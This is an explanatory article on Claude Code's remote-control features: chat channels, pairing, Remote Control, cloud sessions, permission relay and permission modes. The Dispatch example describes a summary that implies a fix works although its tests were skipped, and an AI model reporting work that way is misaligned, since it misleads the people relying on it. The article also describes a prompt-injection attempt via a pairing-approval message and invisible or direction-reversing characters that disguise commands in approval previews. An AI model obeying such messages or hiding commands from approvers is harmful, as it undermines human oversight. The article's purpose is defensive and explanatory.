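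On Telegram and Discord, the developer joins the list by pairing. The developer sends the bot any message, and the bot replies with a code. The developer types a command with that code into the Claude Code session, and the plugin adds the developer's ID to the list. The code only works at the terminal, so a stranger who receives one can't use it without help from someone at the computer.

Pairing stays on after the developer has paired, unless they change the setting. Open Skill Index's *Claude-plugins-official configure*, a copy of the setup instructions Anthropic ships with the Telegram plugin, lists "pairing" as the default policy for direct messages. A stranger who writes to the bot presumably still gets a code and could try to talk the developer into approving it. Anthropic tells users to switch the policy to "allowlist" as soon as they have paired, so that the bot ignores anyone not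 on the list.

Someone might also send a message such as "please approve the pairing code I just received", which could lead Claude to run the command and change the list of allowed senders. Anthropic's instructions for the Discord plugin, as reproduced in Open Skill Index's *Claude-plugins-official access*, tell Claude to refuse. Claude may approve a pairing, add a sender or change the policy only if the user typed the request in the terminal.

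This is a weaker safeguard than the allowlist, because it depends on Claude following an instruction. The allowlist is an ordinary file on the computer that the plugin rereads, so if Claude edited it anyway, the plugin would presumably accept the new sender. The session's permission settings might stop the edit, but only if they require approval for it.

#### Checking the sender and not the room

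A chat message comes with two IDs that are easy to confuse, one for the sender and one for the conversation. Anthropic tells developers to check the sender's ID. If a channel checks only the conversation's ID and the developer adds the bot to a group chat, everyone in the group could give Claude instructions, including people who join later.

The mistake is easy to miss in testing because the two checks give different results only in a group. In a direct message, the conversation has only one other member, so both checks let the same person through.

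Even if a channel checks who sent a message, everyone in a group chat can read Claude's answer, including people who aren't allowed to ask it anything. This is because the reply tool sends the answer to a chat ID. If the developer asks why the payment page is failing and Claude quotes a line from a configuration file, the whole group sees that line.

Anyone on the allowlist can give Claude work and, if the channel has permission relay, approve Claude's actions. The allowlist checks who sent a message, but it doesn't screen text that an approved sender forwards from somewhere else.

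#### The different rule for iMessage

The iMessage channel uses no bot or pairing. When it starts, it finds the user's own addresses in the Mac's message database and automatically accepts messages from those addresses, so the user can reach Claude Code by messaging themselves. To let someone else in, the user adds that person's phone number or Apple ID email address with a command in the terminal.

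This is much easier to set up, but it relies on the user's Apple ID for security. A message can come from any device signed in to that account. If the user's children use an old iPad that is still signed in, they can send instructions to Claude Code.

The channel also needs Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that opens parts of the disk that apps normally can't read, well beyond the message database. The Mac grants it to the app that launched the plugin, usually the terminal. Other programs run from that terminal, including commands that Claude runs, may then get the same access.

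### Turning a channel on

After installing a channel plugin, the user must name it in the `--channels` option each time a session starts, or it can't push messages. An MCP server on the project's list can give Claude tools without being named there, but it can't send events. This protects someone who downloads a project that comes with its own list of servers, because opening the project doesn't let an outsider send messages into the session. During the preview, the `--channels` option doesn't appear in Claude Code's built-in help.

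Anthropic also limits which plugins can register as channels. The default approved list contains the channel plugins in Anthropic's official marketplace, including Telegram, Discord, iMessage and the practice channel, fakechat. Plugins from the community marketplace aren't on it. If a user names a plugin that isn't approved, Claude Code starts normally but doesn't register the channel, and a notice at startup gives the reason.

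Developers can bypass the list with a second option, `--dangerously-load-development-channels`, which the build-failure example uses. It applies only to the channels named with it and asks for confirmation first. Claude Code ignores it in non-interactive mode, where it can't show the confirmation. Anthropic warns against using it for channels from untrusted sources. It is the only way for developers to run their own channels without approval from Anthropic or an organization's administrator. Entrabot was running this way a month after launch.

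The route to approval seems to have narrowed. In May, Anthropic invited developers to submit channels to the official marketplace for a security review. By November, it was directing developers who already worked with one of its partner contacts to ask that person about a listing. Since 26 March, Team and Enterprise administrators have also been able to replace the approved list with their own, which can include plugins their organization wrote.

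Administrators can block channels completely only with the master setting, channelsEnabled. An empty list of approved plugins blocks ordinary channels, but users can still load others with the development option. The default for channelsEnabled depends on how the user signs in.

| Type of account | Are channels available by default? |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max or Ultra subscriber without an organization | Yes |
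| Team or Enterprise | No, until an owner enables them |
| API key, in an organization without managed settings | Yes |
| API key, in an organization with managed settings | No, until an administrator enables them |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry | Not available |

An API key is a credential that lets developers pay for Claude by usage instead of by subscription. Managed settings are rules that an organization sets for Claude Code and that its users can't override. Anthropic seems to treat these settings as a sign that someone is in charge of security and should decide about channels.

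If a company uses API keys but has never written managed settings, its developers can connect Telegram to a session on company code without anyone's approval. On a Team plan, the same developers would have to ask. This may be fine for a small firm, but a larger one might not know that channels are on.

### What has changed since launch

Channels were still a research preview in late November 2026, eight months after launch. Anthropic was rolling them out gradually and warned that the --channels option and the notification format might change, so an update to Claude Code could break a developer's private channel.

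The basic mechanism has changed little, but more people can now use channels. The Decoder reported that channels required a claude.ai login at launch, so developers who paid by API key couldn't use them. Anthropic added API-key sign-in on 4 May. The iMessage channel arrived earlier, since a spring version of Anthropic's guide lists it but excludes API keys.

A mid-2026 copy of Anthropic's plugin directory shows about 100,000 installs of the Telegram plugin, slightly more than for the plugin for Jira, the project-tracking tool, which suggests some demand. But some of the people who installed it probably never used it regularly, because it takes more work than most plugins. The user has to create a bot and pair an account, then include the --channels option every time they start a session. MacStories' reviewer followed the instructions carefully and still had to go back and install Bun, the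 separate program that runs the plugins.

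## Where the work runs: the user's computer or Anthropic's servers

Dispatch and channels need a computer that stays awake with the right program open. So does Remote Control, which lets the user control a running Claude Code session from a phone. A cloud session runs on remote servers (Anthropic's by default) and continues when the user's computer is off.

In all four arrangements, the AI model runs on remote servers, so any text Claude reads leaves the computer. They differ in where the rest of the agent runs, which is the software that opens files and executes commands for Claude. The table compares them using Anthropic's documentation for Dispatch, channels, Remote Control and Cowork in the cloud.

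| | Dispatch | Channels | Remote Control | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | The user's computer | The user's computer | The user's computer | A sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Files it can reach | Files and apps the user has opened to Cowork | Whatever the open Claude Code session can reach | The same, plus files sent from the phone | Uploads, connected services and code repositories; folders on the computer only through the open desktop app |
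| What Anthropic stores | Presumably the message thread | No extra copy that Anthropic mentions | The session transcript | The session and the files Claude delivers |
| If the computer sleeps | Work stops | Work stops | Work stops, and the session reconnects on waking | Work continues without the computer's files |
| If the computer loses its network | Work stops | Work stops and no messages arrive | The phone loses contact until the session reconnects | Work continues without the computer's files |
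| If the program closes | Work stops, and the task may end | The session ends | The session goes offline until someone restarts it | Work continues without the computer's files |

Some of these entries are inferences. Anthropic doesn't say what it stores for Dispatch, but the phone and desktop show the same thread, and according to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* its messages pass through Anthropic's servers. "Work stops" in the network row means Claude can't take another step because it can't reach the model. A command already running on the computer could still finish.

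### Remote Control

A developer who is halfway through a change can type `/remote-control` into the Claude Code session and continue on another device, opening the session from a web link, a QR code or the session list in the Claude app. The command also works in the desktop app and in the code editor VS Code.

The connection works in four steps.

1. The session on the computer registers with Anthropic's servers and polls them for work.
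2. The developer types "run the tests again" on the phone, and the app sends the message to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's servers relay the message to the session over a streaming connection.
4. Claude Code runs the tests on the computer and sends the results back by the same route.

The computer makes only outbound connections, as it does when it loads a web page, and never opens a port for incoming traffic. Home routers and company firewalls usually allow this without changes, and a stranger scanning the internet finds no open port to attack. The build-failure channel in the previous section, by contrast, had to listen on a port. With Remote Control, the weak point is the Claude account, because anyone who can sign in as the developer can open the session. Anthropic uses several short-lived credentials for the connection, each good for a single purpose, so a stolen one should be of limited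 use.

Anthropic also stores the messages it relays. While Remote Control is connected, it keeps a transcript of the user's messages, Claude's replies and the tool activity, so that a second device can show the whole conversation and the session can resume after a network drop. If Claude has opened a file of customer addresses, some of those addresses are presumably in the transcript. File access stays on the user's machine, as Anthropic says, but the files' contents may leave it. Organizations can't use Remote Control if they have zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their data, or Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

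A phone connected this way shows much more than Dispatch does by default. The developer can follow the conversation as it happens, see the changes to the code, stop a background task, and send photos and files from the phone to the session. In a browser, the developer can also fork the session, which starts a copy from an earlier point while the original keeps running.

Some problems still require a terminal on the computer. If the Slack connector's authorization expires, for example, the developer can't get a new authorization link from the phone. They have to return to the computer to run a command, unless they have set up SSH, which lets them log in from another computer.

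When Remote Control launched, a session ended after about ten minutes without a network. An ordinary session now keeps trying to reconnect for as long as the outage lasts. The ten-minute limit still applies in server mode, where one process waits for connections and can run several sessions at once. If that process stops, the user has about four hours to bring its sessions back.

If the phone loses contact with the computer, it shows a message such as "Can't reach". The developer can't tell from this message whether Claude stopped when the computer did or is still carrying out the last instruction, which the developer can't change while the phone is disconnected.

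Users can also have Remote Control start automatically with every session. A settings file inside a project can turn this off but can't turn it on, so a downloaded project can't connect its user's sessions without the user's permission. Remote Control was first limited to Max and is now available on all paid plans, although on Team and Enterprise an owner has to enable it first. It still requires a claude.ai login, so developers who pay by API key can use channels but not Remote Control.

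### Trusted Devices

Anyone holding an unlocked phone signed in to a developer's Claude account could steer the sessions on the developer's computer. On 25 June, Anthropic introduced Trusted Devices, which lets Team and Enterprise administrators require more than a signed-in account. Individual subscribers can now turn it on too. It is still in beta and off by default.

With the setting on, a phone, browser or desktop app has to enrol before it can view or steer a Remote Control session. Enrolment gives the device its own credential. Anthropic offers enrolment only shortly after a full sign-in, so someone who has taken over an old browser session can't use it to add a device without signing in again.

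The sign-in must also be no more than 18 hours old. After that, the next attempt to use Remote Control prompts the user for a face scan, fingerprint or passkey, which renews the sign-in immediately. A hardware security key or a fresh sign-in also works. The device checks the face or fingerprint itself, and Anthropic stores only the device's public key and basic details such as its name.

If the developer signs in on an enrolled phone at eight in the morning and a thief snatches it unlocked at noon, Trusted Devices would not ask the thief for anything until two the next morning. The developer shouldn't wait until then. Removing the phone from the list in the account settings, using another device, revokes its credential immediately. If the developer can't sign in, an administrator (which individual subscribers don't have) can choose "Sign out everywhere". This revokes all of the developer's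 sessions and enrolled devices, so the developer then has to enrol the remaining devices again.

A removed device can enrol again after a new sign-in. A thief who can read the developer's email on the stolen phone may be able to sign in, so the email account needs protecting too.

When an organization turns the setting on, sessions that are already running stay unprotected until they end. The setting covers Remote Control and what Anthropic calls "Computer access" in Cowork, but Anthropic doesn't say whether this includes Dispatch. It can't protect a Telegram channel, because those messages arrive through Telegram, not the Claude app.

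### Cloud sessions

A cloud session moves the agent itself off the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each Cowork cloud session gets its own sandbox on Anthropic-managed servers, where Claude runs its commands. All internet traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy lets Claude reach only permitted destinations, and Claude can't change the proxy's settings.

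The sandbox can't connect to private addresses either. If a company keeps its sales database on an internal network, a program on an employee's laptop may be able to query it, but a program in the cloud sandbox can't. Connectors work differently because Anthropic's servers make their calls and keep the authorization tokens outside the sandbox. Code in the sandbox therefore can't steal a Slack token, although Claude can still use Slack in whatever way the connector permits.

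To open a file on the user's computer, the session sends a request through Anthropic to the Claude desktop app. The app can open only folders the user has connected, and it checks each request against the user's permissions. Claude then works on a copy of the file in the cloud. If the app is closed, the session continues without the file.

Claude Code's cloud sessions suit a developer who wants to work on a repository that isn't on their computer, or to run several tasks at once.

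Anthropic's pages differ on what happens to the sandbox afterwards. The architecture overview says it is destroyed when the session ends. *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*, Anthropic's guide for Team plans, says the virtual machine stops after a few idle minutes, Anthropic saves its disk as an encrypted snapshot, and the environment expires 30 days after it was created. The two pages may describe older and newer versions of the product. Asking Claude to deliver a half-finished spreadsheet is the safe way to keep it, because Anthropic saves delivered files but doesn't promise to keep the working files behind them.

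According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a deleted task disappears from the user's history immediately, but Anthropic can take up to 30 days to remove it from its storage systems.

In 2025, OpenAI also began letting users start tasks for its coding agent, Codex, from the ChatGPT phone app, read the resulting code changes there and open a pull request. Each task ran in a separate cloud environment with a copy of the user's repository. As with a Claude Code cloud session, the user's computer could be off, but Codex had access only to the repository and whatever the user had set up in the cloud environment, not to files that existed only on the user's laptop.

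### From the desktop to the cloud

On 7 July, Anthropic released Cowork on the web and in the phone app and began running sessions on its own servers. Max subscribers got it first, as a beta. MacRumors' *Claude Cowork Expands to iPhone and the Web* (2026) reported that Claude could now work with no device online and would alert the user when it needed permission. People who couldn't install the desktop app could now use Cowork too.

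Only the new cloud sessions could continue with the laptop closed. Some press coverage that month wrongly said Dispatch could too, an understandable mistake since both features let someone send Cowork a task from a phone.

Access expanded to more plans in August. On 25 August, Anthropic also extended memory to Cowork in the cloud, so Claude could use what it remembered from a user's chats during a task and add new information from the task to its memory. Local sessions did not get this feature, which gave users another reason to switch to the cloud.

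On 16 September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with ordinary chat for Pro and Max subscribers. Users who have the new version no longer choose a mode before they type, and they can't go back to separate modes. Claude starts with a chat and moves to a cloud session if the request needs one.

Vonk (2026), in *Cowork and chat become one Claude*, accepts that choosing a mode was a nuisance but points out that Claude now makes that choice and the same model then does the work, so nothing independent checks whether a long task was needed. Choosing Cowork by hand also gave users a moment to think about the size of the request. This seems right, though a wrong guess probably does little harm for most requests. Someone who wanted a two-line answer and got a slide deck has lost some time and part of their usage allowance.

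The bigger change for individual subscribers came on 6 October, when new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans began running only in the cloud. Anthropic removed the "Only on your computer" option and moved anyone who had chosen it to the cloud the next time they opened the desktop app. Tasks already started on a computer stay there until the user finishes them. Scheduled tasks moved to the cloud automatically.

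Organizations have had more time to move to the merged version. It became generally available to Enterprise customers on 23 October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), and administrators can control access by role. Anthropic planned to turn it on by default for Team plans on 1 December unless an owner chose to keep it off. The separate version of Cowork is due to end for those plans on 1 February 2027. These dates don't apply to organizations with zero data retention, which can't use the merged version yet.

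Anthropic has not kept all its help pages in step with these changes.

- In its guide to Cowork in the cloud, Anthropic still describes a switch for running new tasks locally. Individual subscribers lost that choice on 6 October. The instructions may still be right for organizations that use the separate version.
- In the architecture overview, Anthropic still tells Team and Enterprise customers that chat and Cowork will stay as they are. The October announcement and the Team schedule contradict this.
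- In its Remote Control documentation, Anthropic still suggests Dispatch as a way to send a task from a phone, without mentioning that new users can't get it.

### The current status of Dispatch

Dispatch is in limited beta on some Pro, Max and Ultra plans and is closed to new users. Existing users can keep using it "for now", according to Anthropic's help article. Anthropic tells everyone else to use Cowork in the cloud.

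The closing probably came with the September merger. On 25 September, Vonk found it listed as a current limitation in Anthropic's help pages and noted that the blog post announcing the merger had left it out. Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November don't mention it either, and they give no date for shutting Dispatch down and no sign of reopening it. A reopening looks unlikely, since Anthropic has moved the rest of Cowork to the cloud on individual plans.

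Anthropic's documentation also leaves it unclear where some Dispatch tasks now run. In the Dispatch article, Anthropic still says the work happens on the user's desktop. But under the October rule, new Cowork sessions on individual plans run in the cloud, and according to Anthropic's architecture overview, only tasks that started before 6 October run locally on Pro and Max. Neither the rule nor the overview includes an exception for Dispatch.

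The Cowork tasks that Dispatch starts may still run on the user's computer, as an undocumented exception, or they may now run in the cloud and reach the computer through the desktop app. Users might not notice the difference, because either way a task that needs local files requires an awake computer and an open app. But it would matter for privacy, because if the tasks run in the cloud, the files Claude opens would go to Anthropic's servers. Coding tasks are less affected, because Dispatch starts them in Claude Code, which can still run locally.

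### What users gained and lost

The main benefit is that work no longer depends on one computer. A user can start a long task, close the laptop and read the result on a phone. Anthropic's example is a client-meeting briefing scheduled for six on Monday morning. Claude reads the emails, transcripts and recent news, writes the briefing and leaves a follow-up email as a draft.

This suits much of what people do with Cowork, judging by the usage figures in Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. More than 90% of Cowork use was not software development. The two largest categories, business operations and content creation, made up roughly half of all use. Anthropic doesn't explain how it sorted the tasks, or whether the percentages count tasks, users or time. The 90% figure is also less surprising given that Anthropic sells Claude Code for programming and designed Cowork for other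 work.

The figures don't show how much of this work depends on local files. One of Anthropic's examples is reconciling a quarter's spending and writing a memo about it, which Claude could do in the cloud if the accounts are in a connected service. Another is turning a folder of contracts into a list of renewal dates. If the folder is on a laptop, Claude can reach it only while the desktop app is open.

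Individual users can no longer run Cowork locally, which changes what data leaves their computers. Suppose a consultant asks Claude to total a spreadsheet with 50,000 rows of a client's sales. In a local session, Claude could write a short program and run it on the consultant's computer, and only the column names and the total would need to reach the model. In a cloud session, the desktop app sends a copy of the whole spreadsheet to Anthropic. Anthropic fetches only the files a task needs and deletes the copies when the user deletes the session, but a consultant whose contract forbids uploading client files can't use Cowork for this task.

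Anthropic suggests Claude Code in the desktop app for people who want new tasks to stay on their computers. To move an existing Cowork task, the user downloads its data, opens the folder in Claude Code and runs `/port-task-data`. The local files and history then remain on the computer. But Claude Code was built for programmers and can run commands directly on the computer, whereas local Cowork ran them in a virtual machine. The consultant would keep the spreadsheet on their own computer but would have to set up a sandbox to get similar protection.

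Cloud Cowork also doesn't fully replace Dispatch for people who never had it. A cloud session can open folders on a computer only if the user started the session on the desktop or it is a scheduled task. Suppose the product manager on the train wants a status report from a spreadsheet on the office computer. With Dispatch, a message from the phone was enough. In a cloud session started from the phone, Claude can't open the spreadsheet, even if the office computer is awake with the app running. The manager would have to start the session at the desk and continue it from the train, or keep the spreadsheet in a service such as Google Drive.

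## Approving an agent's actions from a phone

Dispatch and Remote Control show permission prompts in the Claude app, so a user who is out can answer them there. Channels need permission relay for this. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.81* lists permission relay among the changes in that version of Claude Code, which followed the one that introduced channels.

Suppose the developer fixing the payment page has gone to lunch and left a session running with a Telegram channel. Claude has changed the code and is ready to run the tests that contact the payment provider's practice server. The session's settings require approval for that command.

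### Permission relay in four steps

A dialog opens in the terminal and the session waits, as it would without a channel. Anthropic describes four more steps for channels that support relay.

1. Claude Code generates a short request ID, such as `kmtrb`, and sends it to the channel program with the details of the action.
2. The channel program forwards the prompt and the ID to Telegram.
3. The developer replies `yes kmtrb` or `no kmtrb`.
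4. The channel program turns the reply into a verdict, "allow" or "deny", and Claude Code applies it only if the ID matches an open request.

Claude Code, the software around the model, handles this exchange without involving the model. It sends the request, and a reply in the right format goes back to Claude Code without entering Claude's conversation.

The terminal dialog stays open while the phone request is pending, and Claude Code accepts whichever answer arrives first. If a colleague at the developer's desk answers no at 12:11 and the developer sends a yes from the phone at 12:12, Claude Code drops the yes because the request has closed. Likewise, if the developer hastily sends a yes while the colleague is still reading the command, the colleague can no longer refuse it.

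A relayed verdict covers only one action. If the developer allows the tests and Claude then changes another line, Claude has to ask again before rerunning them. This limits the harm from a careless reply, but a task that runs the same tests six times may need six replies. The developer can reduce these requests by saving "always allow" rules for predictable commands at the terminal before leaving.

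Relay covers approvals for tool use, such as running a command or editing a file. The dialogs for trusting a project's folder and using a new MCP server appear only in the terminal. Both usually come up when a session starts, while someone is still at the computer. These decisions also have wider effects than approving a single command, so a short message on a phone would be a poor basis for making them.

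In Remote Control, Claude Code's prompt for consent to spend usage credits on Fable, one of Anthropic's models, appears only on the computer. Anthropic says that if nobody answers it there, the turn ends without a request to the model.

Claude Code relays permission prompts only if the channel program declares that it can handle them and the user has turned the channel on for the session. Since version 2.1.234, released on 17 August, Claude Code must also have registered the program as a channel. Before that, a program that an organization's policy had blocked as a channel could apparently still receive prompts.

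To test relay, a developer should first switch the session to Manual mode. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks most actions without opening a dialog, so there is usually nothing to forward.

### What the request ID protects against

The ID is five lowercase letters long. Anthropic leaves out "l" because it can look like "1" or "I" on a phone. That leaves an alphabet of 25 letters, so the number of possible IDs is

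25 × 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 9,765,625.

The ID ties each answer to one request. Suppose Claude asks to run the tests, a colleague approves this at the desk, and Claude then asks to delete an old branch. The developer had also approved the tests from a phone with no signal, and that "yes" arrives only now. A bare "yes" would approve the deletion, but this one carries the ID of the test request, so it has no effect.

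A similar fault occurred elsewhere in Claude Code. Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Claude Code v2.1.234 Major Updates* that if a user closed a comparison tab in a code editor while Claude Code was asking for confirmation again, it could treat the user's previous input as the answer to the new prompt. Anthropic fixed this in the August release.

The ID also makes typing errors fairly harmless. Each of its five letters could be mistyped as any of 24 others, so a single wrong letter can produce 120 different IDs. If a second request is open at the same time, the chance that its ID is one of those 120 is about 1 in 81,000, and the developer would still have to make the exact typo that produces it.

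Two prompts in one session can also receive the same ID by chance. The probability of at least one repeat is about 1 in 2,000 in a session with 100 prompts and about 5% in a session with 1,000. Once an ID has repeated, Claude Code drops every remote verdict that carries it, and the developer has to answer at the terminal.

The ID in the approval prompt doesn't work as a password, because anyone who can read the chat can copy it. Only the sender allowlist controls who may approve actions. If a developer adds a colleague just so they can ask about a bug fix, that colleague can also approve commands. Anthropic advises users to list only people they trust to approve actions.

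Some reasonable replies fail because the format is strict. Anthropic's example program accepts "y", "yes", "n" or "no" followed by the ID, in upper or lower case. If the developer writes "approve it" or "yes" without the ID, the program passes the text to Claude as an ordinary message and the dialog stays open. Claude might later mistake that "yes" for agreement to something else.

If autocorrect changes the ID into a word, Claude Code drops the verdict without an error. The version of the program that Anthropic published in May still replies "verdict recorded", because it sends that reply without confirming that Claude Code accepted the verdict.

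### What the approver sees

Besides the ID, each request contains the name of the tool, a description of the action and a preview of the tool's exact input. For a shell command, the description is normally Claude's summary and the preview contains the command. The channel program controls which of these the user sees.

In the May example, the message to the phone includes the tool's name and the description but leaves out the preview. A developer using a channel copied from it would read that Claude wants to run the payment tests but would not see the command that supposedly runs them. If Claude has misunderstood the command, or a malicious web page has misled it, the description will probably be wrong. Anyone building a channel should include the preview, even though it makes the message longer.

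#### Long commands

Early versions of Claude Code cut the preview to 200 characters, which was enough for a short command. But Claude often joins several commands into one line, so a developer could see only the commands that run the tests and save the results, and unknowingly approve a later one that replaces the team's shared copy of the code.

Since version 2.1.211, released on 15 July, Claude Code has sent text of up to 3,500 characters, or about 600 words of English, in full. It shortens longer text to the start and end, with a marker between them giving the number of characters omitted. The limit applies separately to each part of the input, so a long file doesn't cause the path where Claude would save it to be cut.

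A phone screen shows so little that the approver may look closely only at the end of a command, which the old limit might have cut off. The middle can still be missing. If Claude tries to write a 10,000-character file, the approver can see that about 6,500 characters are missing but not what they contain.

Anthropic has since adopted a stricter rule for the terminal's list of recently blocked actions. According to the changelog for 30 October, a user can't approve an action there unless they can read it in full, even if the terminal window is just too short to show it all. Anthropic mentions no such rule for relay, so the developer can still approve a command with a gap in the middle. It would be safer to deny the command and ask Claude to split the work into shorter ones.

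#### Deceptive characters

The July release also fixed a security flaw in relayed previews, which had let through characters that could change how an action looked to the approver (Ishikawa, 2026, *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211*).

Some of these characters reverse the direction of text for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. In an English file name, one of them can make a program's name appear to end in "exe.pdf" when it really ends in "fdp.exe". Others are invisible. Lookalike quotation marks could presumably make the preview seem to end early, so the rest of a command looks like a harmless comment.

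Claude Code now neutralizes all of these and reduces each run of spaces to a single space. Otherwise, long padding could push the dangerous part of a command off a phone screen while leaving it visible on a large monitor. Collapsing the spaces may also remove a script's layout and make it harder to read. In August, Anthropic (2026) announced a related fix for the approval dialog, where tabs or invisible characters could previously hide part of a command.

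#### Credentials

A command sometimes contains an API key or an access token. If the preview includes this credential, it ends up in the chat history and perhaps on the phone's lock screen, where anyone nearby can read it. Claude Code now replaces credentials it recognizes with "[REDACTED]".

Masking can also hide too much. According to Ishikawa, the August release stopped it from hiding commands, file paths and destinations, which suggests that earlier masking did hide them. An approver needs to know whether Claude is about to send a file to the company's own server or to an unknown one. Claude Code therefore never masks text that contains characters typical of commands, paths or web addresses.

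It also misses some secrets. A password chosen by a person has no recognizable prefix, so it reaches the chat unmasked. Ishikawa wrote in August that Claude Code still completely masked large private keys, the long blocks of text that give access to servers, but by November Anthropic was warning that they could pass through. Anthropic may have changed the behaviour in between. It is safest to assume that a private key in a command will reach Telegram.

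These protections depend on the version of Claude Code on the developer's computer. Older versions still send the short, unfiltered preview, even if the chat app is up to date.

### What happens if nobody answers

If nobody answers a permission prompt within ten minutes, Dispatch treats it as denied and carries on, according to Anthropic. A channel session pauses until someone answers, whether or not the channel has relay. Remote Control also keeps permission prompts open, along with any questions Claude asks the user.

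Remote Control does set a time limit for some other dialogs. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, for example, Claude Code may ask which model should continue. It waits five minutes by default, then closes the dialog without taking any action. Users can change that limit or remove it.

Suppose the developer asks Claude at noon to fix the payment bug, run the tests and write a short summary for the team. Claude finishes the fix at 12:10 and asks for permission to run the tests, which take eight minutes. The summary takes another five. The developer's phone is in a coat pocket, so they don't see the request until 12:35.

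| Time | Dispatch | Channel with relay | Remote Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:10 | The prompt goes to the Claude app | The prompt appears in the terminal and in Telegram | The prompt appears in the terminal and in the Claude app |
| 12:20 | The request expires and Claude starts the summary | The session waits | The session waits |
| 12:25 | The summary arrives without test results | The session waits | The session waits |
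| 12:35 | The developer asks for the tests and approves a new prompt | The developer replies yes with the ID | The developer allows the action in the app |
| About 12:43 | The tests finish | The tests finish | The tests finish |
| About 12:48 | A corrected summary arrives | The summary arrives | The summary arrives |

If the developer had answered before 12:20, all three would have finished at about the same time. Without relay, the channel session would have waited until the developer got back to the desk. If that was at 13:00, the summary would have been ready at about 13:13.

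Dispatch delivers something first, at 12:25, but its summary is easy to misread. Claude might write that it corrected a rounding error and that the payment page should now work. The word "should" may be the only sign that nobody has tested the fix. The task's status is "completed", as it would be if the tests had passed. A developer who forwards the summary to the team over lunch could be announcing a fix that fails its first test.

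Claude may well mention the missing tests, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will. The developer can reduce the risk by stating in the original request that the summary must list every step Claude skipped or couldn't get permission for. This is more reliable than remembering to open the transcript afterwards.

The ten-minute rule works well when the missing step is optional. If Claude can't get permission to read one of twelve news sites, a briefing based on the other eleven is more useful than no briefing. The rule works badly when the rest of the task depends on the missing step, because Claude's later work then relies on something that hasn't happened. With a channel or Remote Control, the developer can easily see that the task is unfinished, but the whole session may have waited 25 minutes for approval of a single command.

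Dispatch users may also see more approval prompts than they expect. Some tools require approval on every call, even if the user has chosen to always allow them. A Code task started by Dispatch can run without the folder's own permission rules, so a command the developer already allowed there may need approval again.

On 6 November, Anthropic added a Claude Code setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that denies any action that would otherwise wait on a permission prompt and lets Claude continue. This is similar to Dispatch, but without the ten-minute wait. The setting suits a job that must finish overnight, but it leaves relay with no prompts to forward, so a developer who was ready to answer by phone can't do so.

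When Anthropic announced Cowork in the cloud, it gave no time limit for answering the questions that Claude sends to the user's phone.

### Why a notification may come late

Developers can answer an open prompt only if they know about it. According to Anthropic, Dispatch sends its own push notifications. With a channel, the alert comes from the developer's chat app, such as Telegram, so muting the chat also silences alerts for Claude's requests.

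Remote Control launched without push notifications. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.110* records that in April Claude gained a tool for sending them. Claude Code's settings now have two notification switches. One lets Claude decide when to send a notification, for example at the end of a long task, and the other covers permission prompts and questions. A developer who turns on only the first may hear that a task has finished but not that Claude is waiting for approval. The developer can also ask for a particular alert in the instruction, such as a message when the tests finish.

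The phone has to use the same account and organization as Claude Code, and its owner has to allow notifications from the Claude app. If Claude Code shows a message that no phone is registered, opening the Claude app on the phone usually refreshes the connection.

Even then, the phone may hold a notification back. On an iPhone, a Focus mode can silence it, and the notification summary can hold it until a scheduled time. On Android, battery saving can delay it. If an alert arrives fifteen minutes late, a Remote Control task is only held up for that long, because the prompt is still open. With Dispatch, the request has already expired by then. Anyone who relies on Dispatch should therefore exempt the Claude app from these features.

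Claude Code also holds back Remote Control notifications while the user is typing in the connected terminal or has it in focus, so the phone doesn't buzz when the user can already see the prompt. But a developer might walk away with the terminal still in focus, and Anthropic doesn't say how soon notifications would resume. Locking the screen before leaving may help, and a test notification from across the room would show what happens on a particular computer.

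Users who want no notifications while they are at the machine can have another program create a marker file when the screen unlocks and delete it when the screen locks. Claude Code sends no notifications while the file exists. If that program crashes and leaves the file behind, notifications stay off after the screen locks, and a user who is away would have no reason to suspect that Claude is waiting.

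## Letting the agent act without asking

A developer can answer permission prompts by phone over lunch, but not while asleep. Suppose the developer with the payment page wants Claude to move the program to a new version of the payment provider's library. The job will take hours, so the developer starts it at 22:00 and goes to bed. If Claude asks at 22:20 for permission to run a command, a session in Manual mode waits until morning with only twenty minutes of work done.

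An agent that doesn't have to stop and ask can work through the night. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories, quotes a user who left one working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning.

Many users had already removed permission prompts themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June about half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can run shell commands itself. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

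### From manual approval to no checks

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* compares. The table puts them roughly in order of freedom.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Claude asks |
| Plan | Reading, and commands for exploring the code | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
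| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and simple file commands in the project folder | Claude asks |
| Don't ask | Reading, and actions the user allowed in advance | Claude Code denies them |
| Auto | Reading, most edits in the project folder, and whatever the classifier approves | The classifier blocks them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few still need a person |

Users can add rules to any mode. An allow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` lets Claude run one named command, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule forbids an action even in bypass mode. For the overnight job, the developer could list the necessary commands and choose "Don't ask", so that Claude never waits. But it's hard to predict every command in a job of several hours. If the list omits the command that installs the new library, Claude has to work without that library.

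Auto mode was once an option and is now the default. New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans have started in it since 14 August, and recent versions use it by default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Sessions in organizations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration still start in Manual mode.

The developer should check the mode before leaving the desk. With Remote Control, the phone app offers Manual, Accept edits and Plan, but can't switch a session to auto or bypass. Cloud sessions offer auto mode but not bypass.

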